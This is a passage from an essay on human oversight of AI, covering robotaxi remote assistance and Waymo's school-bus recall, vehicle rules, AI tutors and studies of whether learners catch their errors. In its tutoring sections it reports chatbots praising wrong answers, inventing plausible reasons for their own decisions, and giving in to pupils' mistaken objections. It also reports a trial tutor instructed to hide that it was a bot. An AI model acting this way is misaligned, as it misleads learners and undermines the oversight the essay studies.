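3. A trained agent looks at the scene and answers the question, approves the plan or suggests another path.
4. The car compares the advice with what its sensors now detect, and then follows it, delays or refuses.

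At Waymo, software assigns each request to an available agent certified for that type of question, and the answer usually arrives within seconds. Meanwhile, the car keeps making its own decisions and resolves most of its questions before the agent replies. Waymo's letter describes a car that waited to follow a suggested path because it had detected a cyclist about to cross the path.

In remote driving, by contrast, a distant person steers, accelerates and brakes. Tesla permits this as a last resort, when a car is stuck in a bad position. The operator can take over only when the car is almost stationary, and can't exceed 10 mph. Waymo has a tool that lets an agent prompt a stopped car to move at 2 mph onto the shoulder of a fast road, but says it has never used the tool outside training.

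Communication delay matters much more in remote driving than in remote assistance. If a signal takes 250 milliseconds each way, a remote driver sees the road as it was a quarter of a second ago, and her command takes another quarter of a second to reach the car. At 50 km/h the car travels about 7 metres in that half second, not counting her reaction time. An assistant advising a stationary car can take several seconds to think, so an extra quarter of a second hardly matters unless the scene is changing quickly.

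Remote assistance is limited because the car has to request it. Waymo's agents do not watch cars for signs of trouble, so they would not normally catch a failure that the car does not report, whereas a supervising driver might.

### What the companies told Senator Markey

Markey wrote to the companies on 3 February 2026. At a Senate hearing the next day, Waymo's chief safety officer revealed that some of the company's assistants work in the Philippines, according to Axios' *Senator calls for federal oversight of remote helpers for autonomous vehicles* (2026). The following account draws on the companies' letters, their follow-up messages to Markey's staff, and the Office of Senator Edward J. Markey's *Remote Back Seat Operators*, which analyses both.

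| Company | Where assistants work | One-way communication delay | Remote driving |
|---|---|---|---|
| Aurora | Texas, Pennsylvania | Not given | No |
| May Mobility | Michigan | 100–140 ms; 500 ms at worst | No |
| Motional | Nevada | 300 ms from car to agent; 80 ms back | No |
| Nuro | United States | 200 ms | No |
| Tesla | Texas, California | Not given | Up to 10 mph, as a last resort |
| Waymo | Arizona, Michigan, Philippines | Median 150 ms in the US; 250 ms abroad | No, apart from the unused 2 mph tool |
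| Zoox | United States | 333 ms at worst | No |

Waymo had about 70 assistants on duty worldwide at any time, for a fleet of more than 3,000 cars. It published the same staffing and delay figures in *Advice not control* (2026), a statement on its website. About half of its assistants are in the Philippines, where they need a local driving licence, good English and training in US road rules. Assistants in the United States handle the most complex tasks, such as responding to collisions.

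Markey's report treats the foreign licences and longer delay as serious risks. Differences in road rules are a reasonable concern, but the report cites no incident involving an agent abroad. On delay, it cites research suggesting that 300 milliseconds can make remote driving dangerous, but acknowledges that nobody has established a dangerous level for remote assistance.

Fatigue could matter as much as location, because effective oversight requires self-control as well as knowledge. Aurora's assistants work 12-hour shifts with breaks, while May Mobility's work for less than eight hours and take a 10-minute break for every 75 minutes worked. Waymo says its agents can log out whenever they are tired, and that the system then reassigns their requests. Several companies also ban personal phones, test for drugs and review agents' answers.

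None of the seven companies would disclose how often people step in. Aurora wrote that the frequency "varies". May Mobility said the figures would not be comparable between companies and could mislead, and Waymo called them trade secrets. Waymo also argued that the number of requests reveals little about its software, because a car may ask for help even when it could proceed confidently.

This last argument has some merit, since a car that requests help with every odd traffic cone may be safer than one that never does. But Markey also asked for the proportion of sessions in which human input changed the car's plan, and cautious requests would not inflate that figure in the same way. No company provided it. Motional came closest to reporting a trend. It said that help with unusual stationary obstacles fell from about 90% of its remote interactions in 2022 to about 6%, but this doesn't show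 that the total number of interactions fell.

The public can't tell from Waymo's staffing figures whether human help is a routine part of a trip or a rare exception. Waymo's cars drive more than 4 million miles a week, or roughly 340 miles for every hour that an agent is on duty. If each request took 30 seconds, the agents could handle one about every three miles, but they might also spend most of their time waiting.

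### Records, investigations and recalls

Investigators, regulators and engineers can also intervene after an incident to prevent a repeat, but they need records to do so. A conventional event data recorder stores information such as speed and braking for a short period around a crash. A driverless car's logs can include camera images, the objects it detected, the paths it considered and any conversation with a remote assistant. May Mobility logs its remote assistants' proposals and records their screens, so an investigator can compare what an assistant saw with what they advised.

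A car's log might show that the car predicted a cyclist would stop without explaining why it made that prediction. To investigate why, engineers can change one thing in the recorded scene and rerun the software, as researchers do to test whether an explanation is faithful. They need the company's data and usually its software to do this. Investigators also have to be sure that the record is complete, as regulators learned when Cruise gave them an incomplete account of a 2023 crash in San Francisco.

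In the United States, NHTSA can demand this material. On 3 December 2025 it sent Waymo *Information Request ID PE25013-1* (2025) as part of an investigation into cars that passed stopped school buses. For each incident, NHTSA asked for:

- all video recorded by or of the car, usually from at least 30 seconds before the possible violation until at least 30 seconds after it
- video of any involvement by remote assistants
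- a reconstruction showing the car's planned paths and its predictions of what other road users would do
- a "brief explanation" of the decision-making that led to the possible violation

If the behaviour could not be fully understood from the video, Waymo had to add views of whatever else had influenced the decision. NHTSA thus asked for an explanation and the evidence to check it, far more than a passenger gets from a screen. A company that fails to answer promptly and fully faces civil penalties of up to $27,874 per violation per day, up to a maximum of about $139 million for a related series of violations.

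If a company or regulator finds a safety defect, the company may have to issue a recall. For a driverless fleet, the recall is often a software update sent to cars the company already owns. The company can also restrict the cars before engineers have a fix. In a 2026 recall of cars that could enter closed construction zones on freeways, NHTSA noted that Waymo had limited freeway driving while it worked on new software. To set a limit like this, people need to know where the cars fail but not why.

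### Waymo and the school buses

Drivers in the US generally have to stop and wait when a school bus flashes its red lights and extends its stop sign to let children on or off. On 22 September 2025, a Waymo car in Atlanta stopped for a school bus and then drove around the front of it, close to pupils who were getting off. Nobody was supervising from the driver's seat. NHTSA opened an investigation on 17 October after a media report, according to its case summary, *Waymo AV drives around a stopped school bus* (2025). Waymo's cars were driving about two million miles a week, so the agency thought similar incidents had probably already happened.

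How NHTSA found out matters because the federal reporting order covers crashes, and this was not one. By contrast, when a Waymo car struck the nine-year-old in Santa Monica on 23 January 2026, the company notified NHTSA the same day and filed the required report five days later.

Waymo gave its explanation for the school-bus failures in NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025), a form that the manufacturer fills in. Its software included features to keep cars from blocking buses and other priority vehicles. A release dated 20 August, which reached most of the fleet in mid-September, changed how the software predicted the behaviour of other road users. Afterwards, the software sometimes classified a car waiting for a school bus as blocking the bus or another priority vehicle, so the car moved off while children were still boarding or leaving.

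Engineers identified this behaviour in October, and a company committee approved an urgent fix on 30 October. Waymo installed it in all the affected cars between 5 and 17 November. With the fix, the cars no longer prioritise getting out of the way over staying still for a bus with its lights flashing or its stop arm out. On 2 December Waymo decided to recall 3,067 vehicles, all of which already had the fix. It reported 12 citations, dated between 25 September and 14 November, and no collisions.

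This part of the case shows how useful an explanation can be to people who can redesign a system. A passenger who knew that her car had classified itself as blocking the bus could have done little except request a stop, but Waymo's engineers could change the software's priorities in every car within weeks.

But the violations continued. NTSB's *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Passed School Bus Loading Student Passengers* (2026) gives preliminary facts about one in Austin, Texas, on the morning of 12 January 2026. An empty Waymo car was the first vehicle to stop for a school bus on East Oltorf Street. Three other vehicles passed the bus. The car sent a remote assistant the question "is this a school bus with active signals?" Another vehicle went by, and then the assistant, an agent in Novi, Michigan, answered "No". The car drove past the bus while the bus's stop arms were still extended,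 and another vehicle followed.

The car had sent a useful question to a human agent, who answered it incorrectly. Waymo's fix for the earlier fault could not have prevented this, because the car was also relying on the agent's answer. The agent had causal power, in Sterz and colleagues' sense, since a single word was enough to release the car. The agent apparently lacked epistemic access, but the NTSB has not yet determined why. The video might have been unclear or out of date, or the agent might have missed the lights.

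In his report, Markey asks whether this agent held a US driving licence. The agent was in Michigan, so the incident doesn't support the report's concern about staff abroad. It does weaken the companies' assurance that their cars will reject dangerous advice. A car can check a suggested path against its sensor data and reject the path if it would hit a cyclist. Checking the advice is much harder when the car requested help because it couldn't interpret that data. A safer design might require a second agent to confirm any answer that allows a car to pass a bus, or keep the car stationary until the bus moves.

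Five other vehicles also passed the bus, so the Waymo car behaved no worse than they did that morning. That does not excuse the company, but it is a reason to compare Waymo's rate of violations with that of human drivers before deciding how dangerous the fault is. Waymo's safety board reviewed figures on human drivers when it decided on the recall, but the recall report does not include them.

The NTSB is also investigating a violation in Austin on 25 March, according to Talk1370's *NTSB investigating another event involving a Waymo vehicle*. In November 2026 NHTSA opened a recall query to investigate whether the 2025 fix had worked. The Straits Times' *US opens probe into Waymo vehicles over school bus safety violations* reports that the query covers 2,895 vehicles and that most of the violations happened after Waymo had finished installing the fix. Engadget's *NHTSA investigates if Waymo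 robotaxis are still running school bus stop signs* adds that NHTSA wants to identify what caused the later incidents.

Waymo says it has made significant improvements and has received no citations since March 2026. This is encouraging, but a citation is issued only if somebody records a violation and acts on it, so a lack of citations is weaker evidence than a record of how Waymo's cars behaved at every bus they encountered. In its December letter, NHTSA had asked for the number of these encounters.

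Waymo's explanation may well have been correct for the autumn incidents, but the later ones show that other causes of the same behaviour can remain after one failure is correctly explained. They also show that this kind of intervention can be slow. In *NTSB Investigates Waymo School Bus Incidents*, Koopman expected the board's final report to take 12 to 24 months, during which Waymo would release many new versions of its software.

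### What vehicle rules require

Vehicle rules mostly require records and evidence of safety. The EU AI Act largely leaves detailed vehicle requirements to separate legislation, so the most relevant rules are the following.

| Rules | Records | Proof of safety before use | Explanation of a particular decision |
|---|---|---|---|
| UN Regulation No. 157 | A log of key events | An approval authority audits and tests the system | Not required |
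| Britain's Automated Vehicles Act 2024 | Data duties attached to authorisation | The government must be satisfied that the car can drive safely | No general right for passengers or victims; officials can demand information |
| US federal framework | Crash reports | Manufacturers certify their own vehicles; no federal test of driving ability | When NHTSA demands one in an investigation |

UN Regulation No. 157 applies to Level 3 systems that keep a car in its lane and control its speed. Many countries use the UN's vehicle regulations, but the United States does not. Regulation No. 157 requires a recorder that logs when the system switches on or off, asks the driver to take over, or starts an emergency manoeuvre. An investigator can use the recorder to establish whether the person or the system was driving at a given moment, but it does not record why the car braked.

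In January 2026 a UN working party approved a draft regulation for automated driving systems in general. Under the draft, manufacturers would have to provide a safety case, a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough for its intended use. They would also have to monitor their vehicles on the road and report safety problems. A safety case covers the system as a whole rather than the reasons for particular decisions.

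Under Britain's Act, the government's safety principles must aim for authorised vehicles to be at least as safe as careful and competent human drivers, which is a higher standard than average driving. A company must take responsibility for how each authorised vehicle drives, and services without a responsible person on board need a licensed operator. Withholding safety information from officials, or giving them false information, can be a crime. The Act also creates inspectors who investigate incidents to reduce future risks rather than to assign blame. As of late 2026, the government planned to introduce the full scheme in the second half of 2027.

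The United States has no comparable national approval scheme. Federal standards cover vehicle equipment, and companies certify their own compliance. NHTSA can investigate and seek a recall once it suspects a defect, so its strongest powers apply after a car is already on the road. States add their own permits, and California sets training requirements for remote assistants. NHTSA can also attach conditions when it exempts a vehicle from federal standards, as it did for Zoox's use of remote guidance. But Senator Edward J. Markey's report found no federal standards for remote assistance in general. His office said he had asked NHTSA to investigate the practice and was working on legislation.

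NHTSA's letter to Waymo was therefore closer to a demand for explanation than anything in the UN recorder rules. But Waymo owes that explanation to the agency, so a child who was crossing in front of the bus, or her parents, would have to either rely on NHTSA to publish it or ask a court to order Waymo to disclose its records.

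## Can a child question an AI tutor?

A tutoring program can explain both the subject and its own decisions. If a pupil asks why 3/4 is larger than 2/3, the program can answer that nine twelfths is more than eight twelfths, and she can check this with a drawing or a textbook. If she asks why it gave her a hint or rated her weak at fractions, the answer depends on a calculation about her, so she can't check it in a textbook.

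A chatbot that explains fractions well doesn't thereby show that it can explain its own decisions. It learned to explain fractions from the many explanations in its training text, but that text didn't cover why it would give a particular pupil a particular hint. When a child asks about a hint, the chatbot may therefore give a reason that only sounds likely. A child who has just had a clear and correct lesson from it will probably believe that reason too.

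A program that can calculate a reason may still lose it when putting it into words. *Transparent Adaptive Learning via Data-Centric Multimodal Explainable AI* (Mosleh, Devlin and Solaiman, 2025) proposes using a language model to turn technical explanations into friendly messages. In its example, a Shapley value of −0.3 for algebraic expressions becomes a message that the pupil spent extra time on her last two problems and will therefore get more practice. The Shapley value contains no information about time. Unless the language model also had timing data, it would have invented the claim about extra time, which is the part of the message the pupil is most likely to remember.

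### Can learners tell when a tutor is wrong?

A pupil can usually notice a tutor's mistake only if she already knows what she is using the tutor to learn. *EduWild* (2026), a study of chatbots that teachers set up for their classes, gives the example of a pupil who writes that 7 × 8 = 54 and gets the reply "Exactly right, well done"; she has no reason to object. In another example, a chatbot rejects a pupil's valid proof because it differs from the model answer. That pupil can at least see that the chatbot disagrees with her, although she may assume she is wrong.

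*Can Learners Navigate Imperfect Generative Pedagogical Chatbots?* (Li, Song and colleagues, 2025) measured how often learners catch such mistakes. The researchers programmed a chatbot for introductory statistics to make specific factual errors. Stevens News' *Can Generative Chatbots that Err be Trusted Teachers?* (2025) reports that the 177 participants were college students and adult learners. They had an online textbook, a search engine, a button under every reply for reporting problems, and a small bonus for reporting them. On average, they had only about a 15% chance of reporting an error. Those who encountered errors got 25% to 30% of the practice problems right, compared with 60% to 66% for those whose chatbot made none.

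Some participants may have noticed errors without reporting them, but the drop in practice scores suggests that most errors went unnoticed. Many participants checked a reply only if it conflicted with something they already believed, which is a poor strategy for a beginner. The errors also lowered scores more for people who knew less about statistics.

Children did much better in a 2023 experiment by Helal, Holthaus and colleagues, reported in *When the robotic Maths tutor is wrong*. At an English primary school, a robot called Pepper gave 77 pupils aged about 7 to 11 maths answers written by GPT-3.5. The pupils wrote down their own answer to each question before hearing the robot's, then rated the robot's answer on a row of five faces. They recognised 72% of the wrong answers.

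The published counts show how much this depended on whether the pupil had solved the problem.

| Pupil's own answer | Called the robot wrong when it was wrong | Called the robot wrong when it was right |
|---|---|---|
| Right | 176 of 217 (81%) | 22 of 533 (4%) |
| Wrong | 156 of 243 (64%) | 108 of 248 (44%) |

Pupils who had solved the problem could tell good answers from bad ones. Those who had not solved it caught 64% of the robot's errors but also rejected 44% of its correct answers. Many of them probably noticed only that the robot's answer differed from their own. A tutor is mainly for pupils who can't yet solve the problem, and their objections were a much less reliable sign of a mistake than those of pupils who had solved it.

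Helal's pupils probably did so much better than Li's adults because of how the studies were designed, not because of the participants' ages. The pupils had to judge every answer, and the robot apologised and corrected itself after each mistake, so they soon learned that mistakes were common. Li's participants had to decide for themselves when to be suspicious. A child using a chatbot for homework is in a similar position to those adults, except that she gets no bonus for finding errors and may not have a textbook open.

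Having pupils attempt each problem before the tutor replies might therefore help them catch the tutor's errors. *Turning Errors into Successes* (2026) also recommends this, but because pupils learn by attempting problems and correcting their own mistakes. It also argues that tutors should step in without waiting to be asked. In a trial of Khanmigo, Khan Academy's AI tutor, students used the tutor in only 17% of sessions that included a mistake.

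### What do children believe, and when do they object?

Asia Research News' *Robots versus humans* reports that children aged three to five trusted both people and robots based on how accurate they had been before. But a child can judge an AI tutor this way only if she can tell which of its earlier statements were true. If she can't, she may keep trusting a tutor that has been wrong about fractions for a month.

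Older children seem to be better at finding errors. In *Age Related Differences in Children's Recognition of Errors made by AI Chatbots*, Bakhtiari and Girouard report early results from 149 children aged 7 to 14, about half the planned number. Each child read two statements, from two adults, two doctors or two chatbots, and had to identify which speaker had made an error. Younger children succeeded less often. Helal and colleagues found no such difference between school years, perhaps because they gave every year group the same questions from the Year 3 curriculum. In both experiments, the researchers prompted children to look for errors, so neither shows how often children would suspect an error unprompted.

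Children also begin to consider what kind of machine they are dealing with. In *The Minds That Matter*, they could choose between a robot with a "mind" and one with a "heart". For factual questions, they began to favour the robot with the mind at about seven and a half, and more strongly as they got older. This preference is sensible but limited, because a chatbot can seem very intelligent and still be wrong about fractions.

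Children who say they trust a chatbot may not mean that its answers are true. *How Children Design and Reason about Trustworthy AI Chatbots* (2026) describes pupils aged 10 to 13 and 14 to 18 who built their own chatbots. Some of them designed a chatbot to give wrong answers and called it trustworthy because it consistently did what they had built it to do. A school that surveys pupils about trust in an AI tutor should therefore ask separately whether they think its answers are correct.

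People who notice an error do not always challenge it either. In *Can a Robot Really Care About Me?* (2026), computer science students worked with tutors they believed were either human or AI. They thought less of a tutor after noticing a mistake, but they usually explained it away, especially if the tutor admitted and corrected it. One student discovered only from the model answers that the AI tutor had accepted a wrong description of a piece of code, and called the mistake "expected".

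If a pupil does object, a chatbot may give in too easily. *AI Hallucination from Students' Perspective* (2026) points out that when a chatbot apologises and changes its answer, students cannot tell whether it has corrected an error or is just agreeing with them. A pupil who wrongly insists that 2/3 is larger than 3/4 might get the chatbot to agree. She would have intervened in the narrow sense of changing what the system does, but she would have made its answer worse.

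### Do warnings help?

The easiest remedy is to warn pupils that the tutor can be wrong. *Warning About AI Fallibility Increases Help-Seeking in an Intelligent Tutoring System* (Nagashima, Hladký and Rief, 2026) tested this with 252 seventh-graders, aged 12 and 13, at a school in Tokyo. The pupils practised solving systems of linear equations with hints from a cartoon fox named Maddox. Some saw a message that Maddox could make mistakes and that they should think critically about his guidance. The others saw only a request to read his guidance carefully.

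Pupils who saw the warning asked for 1.09 hints per step on average, compared with 0.75 for the others. Their error rate and the time they took did not differ significantly. Oddly, a warning that cast doubt on Maddox led pupils to ask him for more help. Nagashima and colleagues suggest that some pupils may have wanted to clarify his earlier hints, or may have become less sure of themselves. Maddox never made a mistake, so the experiment could not show whether the warning would have helped pupils to catch one.

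*Supporting Learners' Use of Imperfect Generative Pedagogical Chatbots* (Li, Song and colleagues, 2026) tested changes to a chatbot that made errors. Shorter replies helped learners detect faulty logic. When the chatbot always expressed uncertainty, learners adopted fewer of its wrong answers, but the effects on learning were mixed. This is understandable, because a warning on every reply doesn't show a learner which ones to check. She can ignore the warnings or stop using the chatbot, but if she stops, she also loses its correct explanations.

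### A tutor that students could ask for reasons

Warnings and shorter replies concern what a tutor teaches, but *Toward Personalized XAI* (Conati, Barral and colleagues, 2019) tested explanations of a tutor's decisions. The tutor, a program called the ACSP applet, teaches students an algorithm for solving constraint satisfaction problems, which involve choosing values that obey a set of rules, such as making a school timetable without clashes. The program records how a student uses its tools and compares this with patterns from 110 earlier students. If the comparison suggests that she will learn little, the program gives her a hint, such as advice to use the reset button less.

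Students in one group could click a button labelled "Why am I delivered this hint?" and read up to six pages. One page listed the rules that had led the program to predict low learning. Another showed the arithmetic, and in the paper's example the student's behaviour scored 0 for resembling students who learned a lot and 0.31 for resembling those who learned little. The pages left out some of the more complicated steps, but they were built-in explanations because their numbers came from the calculation used to choose the hint.

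The researchers recruited 72 university students. The program gave no hints to 25 of them because it classified them as not needing any. Of the rest, 30 could open explanations and 17 could not. Six of the 30 never did, so the main comparison was between the 24 who opened at least one explanation and the 17 who had none available.

Students who opened explanations said they trusted the hints more, found them more helpful, and were keener to have them again. On average, they gained 49% of the marks still available to them after the first test, compared with 45% in the other group, but this difference could easily be due to chance. They did not report a significantly better understanding of why the program had given them hints.

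The explanations increased trust but did not clearly increase understanding. The effect on trust may be smaller than it looks, because Conati and colleagues left out the six students who had ignored the explanations, one of whom wrote that the hint had not seemed useful in the first place. Such students would probably have given the hints low ratings, and similar students were kept in the other group. The study also had so few students that it could have missed a modest benefit for learning.

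The study also did not test whether students could tell good hints from bad ones. In an earlier evaluation, the program had classified about 84% of students correctly, so roughly one prediction in six was wrong. A student who read the reasons might have recognised that the program had misjudged her, for example if she had pressed reset several times to try out different approaches. She could ignore the hint or click a button for more detail, but she could not correct the prediction on the explanation pages.

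The effect of the explanations also depended on the student. Less conscientious students tended to learn more with explanations than without them, while more conscientious students tended to learn less. With explanations, good readers found the hints less confusing, but weaker readers found the hints more confusing. All the participants were university students, and many schoolchildren would presumably struggle more with pages of text about rules and weights.

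### Explanations for students who do not ask

The same group later studied students who were unlikely to open explanations. In *Personalizing explanations of AI-driven hints to users' characteristics*, Bahel, Sriram and Conati (2024) recruited university students who scored low on conscientiousness and on "need for cognition", the inclination to take on demanding mental tasks. For 20 of them, the first page of the explanation opened automatically beside each hint. If they closed it quickly, a message encouraged them to stay. The other 16 had to click for explanations, as before.

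| Measure | Explanation opened automatically | Explanation on request |
|---|---|---|
| Students who went beyond the first page | 14 of 20 | 3 of 16 |
| Average time spent looking at explanations, per hint | 34.1 seconds | 6.6 seconds |
| Average learning gain (share of the possible improvement) | 0.7 | 0.2 |

Some students who had to click for an explanation never noticed the button, and others didn't think they needed an explanation. This suggests that just making explanations available will often leave out students they could help. The message about closing the page early did little, since seven of the ten students who saw it dismissed it.

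The difference in learning is large for such a small change to a program, and the study needs repeating with more students. Explanations may not have caused all of the difference. The researchers had also changed the font size and colour of the hints in the automatic version so that students would read the hint before the explanation. Those students might have learned more partly because they noticed the hints. Across both groups, students who looked at explanations for longer tended to learn more, but two of those who spent the longest on them learned very little.

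Opening a page automatically also takes a decision away from the student, who may want to get on with the problem. This seems acceptable if she can close the page. It would be harder to justify for a child if the program had to test her personality first. Bahel and colleagues used questionnaires to select their participants, and they hope future versions will detect such traits from how students use the program. A pupil might then want to know why the tutor classified her as not conscientious.

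### How a pupil could dispute an estimate

An open learner model shows pupils the program's estimate of what they know, often as a bar for each skill. Some versions only display the estimate, but others let pupils edit or dispute it, and the program responds with evidence or a test question.

Suppose the girl who mistyped two fractions can see that her bar for adding fractions has dropped from 0.95 to 0.33. She selects "I disagree" and writes that she pressed the wrong keys. The program shows her the two answers that lowered the estimate: 3/5 instead of 3/4 for 1/4 + 1/2, and 5/7 instead of 5/6 for 2/3 + 1/6. Each time, she hit the key next to the right one. The program can't verify her explanation, so it offers her three new problems at the level she had reached before the mistakes.

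With the same slip, guess and learning rates as in the earlier calculation, one correct answer raises her estimate to 0.72, a second to 0.93 and a third to 0.98. That puts her back above the 0.95 threshold, and she returns to harder work. If she gets the problems wrong, her estimate stays low, and she has better evidence that she needs the practice.

The test lets her change the estimate, which an explanation alone would not, and she doesn't need to know how the program calculates it. Letting her set the estimate herself would be simpler, but then a pupil who wanted to skip fractions could raise it to 0.95 without understanding them.

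The test works only if the program marks it properly. A chatbot that rejected a correct answer because of its unusual form might reject the next three for the same reason, and the test would then seem to confirm that the pupil was wrong. Imran and Bulathwela (2026), in *Catching The Correct Answer Trap*, found that AI models are unreliable at judging the reasoning behind pupils' maths answers. Their best model produced roughly four false alarms for every real misconception it detected, so a tutor that acted on every alarm would give about four in five of the pupils it singled out help with a misunderstanding they did not have. When the program's marking is in doubt, a pupil should be able to ask for a person instead of another automatic test.

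Some evidence suggests that seeing the estimate helps. Conati and colleagues cite a study by Long and Aleven in which an open learner model had a positive effect in an algebra tutor designed to improve students' ability to assess themselves. They also cite a preliminary evaluation of a program for practising job interviews, where an open learner model seemed to improve people's interview skills and their view of their own abilities. As Conati and colleagues describe them, these results concern seeing an estimate, so they are little evidence of the effect of disputing one.

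Conati and colleagues also mention anecdotal evidence that students trusted a tutor more when they could not change its estimate. Perhaps an estimate they can change seems less authoritative. This would be a bad reason to remove the option, because a student who trusts a wrong estimate is worse off than one who doubts it.

Developers can add written explanations to the bars, but the evidence for these comes mainly from adults' opinions. In *Evaluation of LLM-based Explanations for a Learning Analytics Dashboard*, Deriyeva and Paassen (2025) asked 12 people with university teaching experience to rate a display of two simulated students' skills. The raters preferred a language model's explanations to those written by human teachers, and preferred both to a display without any. No students took part, so it is unclear whether a student would understand the explanations or notice a wrong one.

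### When practice goes well and the exam does not

A pupil may have little reason to question a tutor she thinks is helping her. In a field experiment published in *PNAS* in 2025, Bastani and colleagues tested chatbots with nearly a thousand high-school pupils in Turkey. Some practised maths with an ordinary version of ChatGPT, some with a version that gave hints instead of answers, and some without AI. All then took a test without AI.

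According to the Hechinger Report, pupils with ordinary ChatGPT solved 48% more of the practice problems than pupils without AI, but scored 17% worse on the test. Those with the hint-giving version solved 127% more of the practice problems and did about as well on the test as the pupils without AI. In surveys, the pupils with ordinary ChatGPT did not think they had learned less, and those with the hint-giving version thought they had done better on the test, although they had not.

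MindShift reports that the researchers believe pupils used the chatbot as a "crutch", because many just asked it for the answer. Ordinary ChatGPT also solved the problems correctly only about half the time, and its step-by-step method was wrong in 42% of cases. The other version both gave hints and had the correct solutions, so the experiment can't show how much of the harm came from copying and how much from errors.

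Pupils can also misjudge a tutor in the opposite direction. Steinbach, Bhandari and colleagues (2025), in *When LLMs Hallucinate*, gave learners maths feedback with varying amounts of false information. The learners found the feedback less useful as errors increased, but their measured learning did not follow the same pattern. A pupil's opinion of a tutor, good or bad, is therefore weak evidence of whether it is helping her learn.

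Bastani and colleagues did not test explanations of the chatbot's decisions, so their results cannot show whether such explanations would have protected pupils. There is some reason to doubt it, because a pupil who copied an answer could have received a completely accurate account of how the chatbot produced it and still not have known that she couldn't solve the problem alone. The test revealed this because pupils took it without the chatbot, and few are likely to test themselves that way while their practice scores are rising.

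## Can teachers, parents and schools overrule educational AI?

A pupil who is doing well on practice exercises has little reason to complain about her AI tutor, so an adult may have to notice the problem for her. A human tutor can check an AI's message before the pupil reads it, a teacher can step in during the lesson, and a parent or school can challenge a grade or a risk score afterwards. An adult who acts early can often just do something different, but challenging a result afterwards usually means persuading an exam board, an education authority or a court.

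### Tutors who approved every message

*AI tutoring can safely and effectively support students* (2025), by Google's LearnLM team and the maths platform Eedi, reports a trial of LearnLM, a language model adapted for teaching. In May and June 2025, 165 pupils aged 13 to 15 at five UK secondary schools worked through short units of multiple-choice questions and got help when they answered the first question of a unit wrongly. For 91 pupils, the help was a pre-written hint about their particular mistake. The other 74 chatted with a tutor, and software chose at random for each session whether the human tutor would write the messages or LearnLM would draft them. The tutors, 17 experienced teachers, read every draft and then sent, edited or replaced it.

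The tutors sent 74.4% of LearnLM's 3,617 drafts unchanged. The trial's reported approval rate of 76.4% also includes drafts in which they changed only one or two characters, usually to remove an emoji. They most often edited drafts to fix the pacing, because LearnLM tended to keep asking questions after a pupil had found the answer and wanted to move on.

| Pupils who succeeded | Pre-written hint | Human tutor | LearnLM with a tutor's approval |
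|---|---|---|---|
| Retrying the same question | 65.4% | 91.2% | 93.0% |
| On any later question in the unit | 86.8% | 94.9% | 95.4% |
| On the first question of the next unit | 56.2% | 60.7% | 66.2% |

The last row is the best test of learning, since pupils answered that question without help. The LearnLM sessions were 5.5 percentage points ahead of human tutors working alone, but the 95% interval runs from 1.4 points behind to 12.4 points ahead. Supervised LearnLM was therefore probably at least as good as a human tutor, but the evidence that it was better is weak. The companies that make the products ran the trial.

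The approval rate shows that experienced teachers found most of the drafts good enough to send. It is weaker evidence that the drafts were correct, because inattentive tutors could also approve most of them. After the trial, tutors reviewed the messages they had changed and found five factual errors, which the paper presents as 0.1% of all drafts. But any error a tutor had overlooked would be among the 2,691 drafts sent unchanged, which the review, as the paper describes it, did not cover.

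The size of an edit is also a poor guide to its importance. One draft gave the highest common factor of 6 and 9 as 2, and the tutor changed the 2 to a 3. This corrected a mathematical error, but the message counts towards the 76.4% because only one character changed.

No group used LearnLM without a tutor, so the trial can't show how much the tutors' checks helped or whether pupils could have used LearnLM safely alone. The tutors, like the drivers who overrode phantom braking, did not need an explanation to overrule the AI, because they could read the conversation and knew the maths.

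This arrangement depends on the tutor's attention, which is expensive. Of the 17 tutors, 14 chose help with supporting several pupils at once as LearnLM's most useful feature. A school would save money by giving each tutor more conversations, but the tutor would then have less time to read each draft.

The pupils knew less than their tutors. The researchers had told pupils that tutors might use AI, but the screen looked the same with or without it, and LearnLM had instructions not to let pupils know it was a bot. Pupils who wanted to object to AI tutoring therefore could not tell when they were getting it.

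### Live displays for teachers

A teacher with thirty pupils can't approve every message, and software that teaches each pupil separately can leave her with little to do. Dillenbourg, writing for the OECD, describes a study in which Holstein, McLaren and Aleven observed teachers whose classes were using an intelligent tutoring system. The teachers spent on average 47% of the time inactive or outside the classroom, and felt "out of the loop".

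The same researchers then built Lumilo, a pair of smart glasses that showed a teacher symbols above pupils' heads. A symbol might mean that a pupil had stopped working, was rushing through attempts, was asking for hints to avoid thinking, or was persisting without making progress. The teacher usually went over to help, which made up for the software's limits without changing its decisions.

An experiment reported in 2018 involved 286 pupils in 18 middle-school classes taught by eight teachers. Some classes used the tutoring software as usual, some had a teacher wearing glasses that gave only basic information, and some had a teacher whose glasses showed the full display. Pupils learned most with the full display, and the gap between stronger and weaker pupils narrowed.

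Tes' *Smart glasses teachers help pupils learn* (2018) quotes the researchers' caution that knowing a teacher was watching their work may have motivated pupils. But pupils in the basic-glasses classes knew this too, so it probably doesn't explain the whole benefit. The Lumilo experiment is good evidence that teachers can help pupils more when they know who is stuck. It provides little evidence about explanations, because the symbols described the pupils, not the reasons for the software's choices.

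Some newer displays let the teacher change the AI as well. *ClassAid* (2026) describes a system for programming classes that alerts the instructor when a student gives the AI's feedback three "dislikes" during one task. During the lesson, the instructor can look at that student's history and switch the AI's feedback mode for the whole class.

A display can also hide what a teacher needs to check. In *Designing a Meta-Reflective Dashboard for Instructor Insight into Student-AI Interactions* (2026), six instructors tried a tool that summarises students' conversations with a chatbot. They gave it an average usefulness rating of 4.5 out of 5, and one liked the privacy it gave students. But it did not show the student's exact prompts or the chatbot's full replies, and instructors said this made its conclusions harder to judge. If the summary described a student as confused when she had caught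 the chatbot in an error, the instructor would probably help her with the wrong thing.

Teachers often have information about a pupil that the software can't get. *AIED's Unfinished Mission* (2026) describes a system that would ask the teacher questions such as "Was Frank distracted in class?" to help it estimate what a pupil knows. For the girl who mistyped two fractions, a teacher who had seen her struggling with the tablet could answer in a few seconds and spare her a week of easy problems. The researchers are still developing a prototype, called Project Keating, so nobody yet knows whether teachers would answer such questions or find them a nuisance.

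### England's exam grades in 2020

In 2020 the government cancelled England's summer exams because of the pandemic. For each subject, schools sent the exam boards the grade they thought each pupil would have achieved and a ranking of the pupils. The exam regulator, Ofqual, worried that schools would be too generous, so it designed a statistical model to adjust the grades. The model was a set of formulas that people had chosen, unlike the learned models described earlier.

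The model started from the grades that a school's pupils had achieved in a subject over the previous three years. It adjusted these for differences in earlier exam results between the 2020 pupils and their predecessors, then assigned the resulting grades to pupils by rank. If nobody at a school had received an A* in chemistry in those three years, the best chemist in a large 2020 class would get an A at most, however good her work, unless her class had much better earlier results than its predecessors. Very small classes kept the schools' own grades, which tended to benefit private schools.

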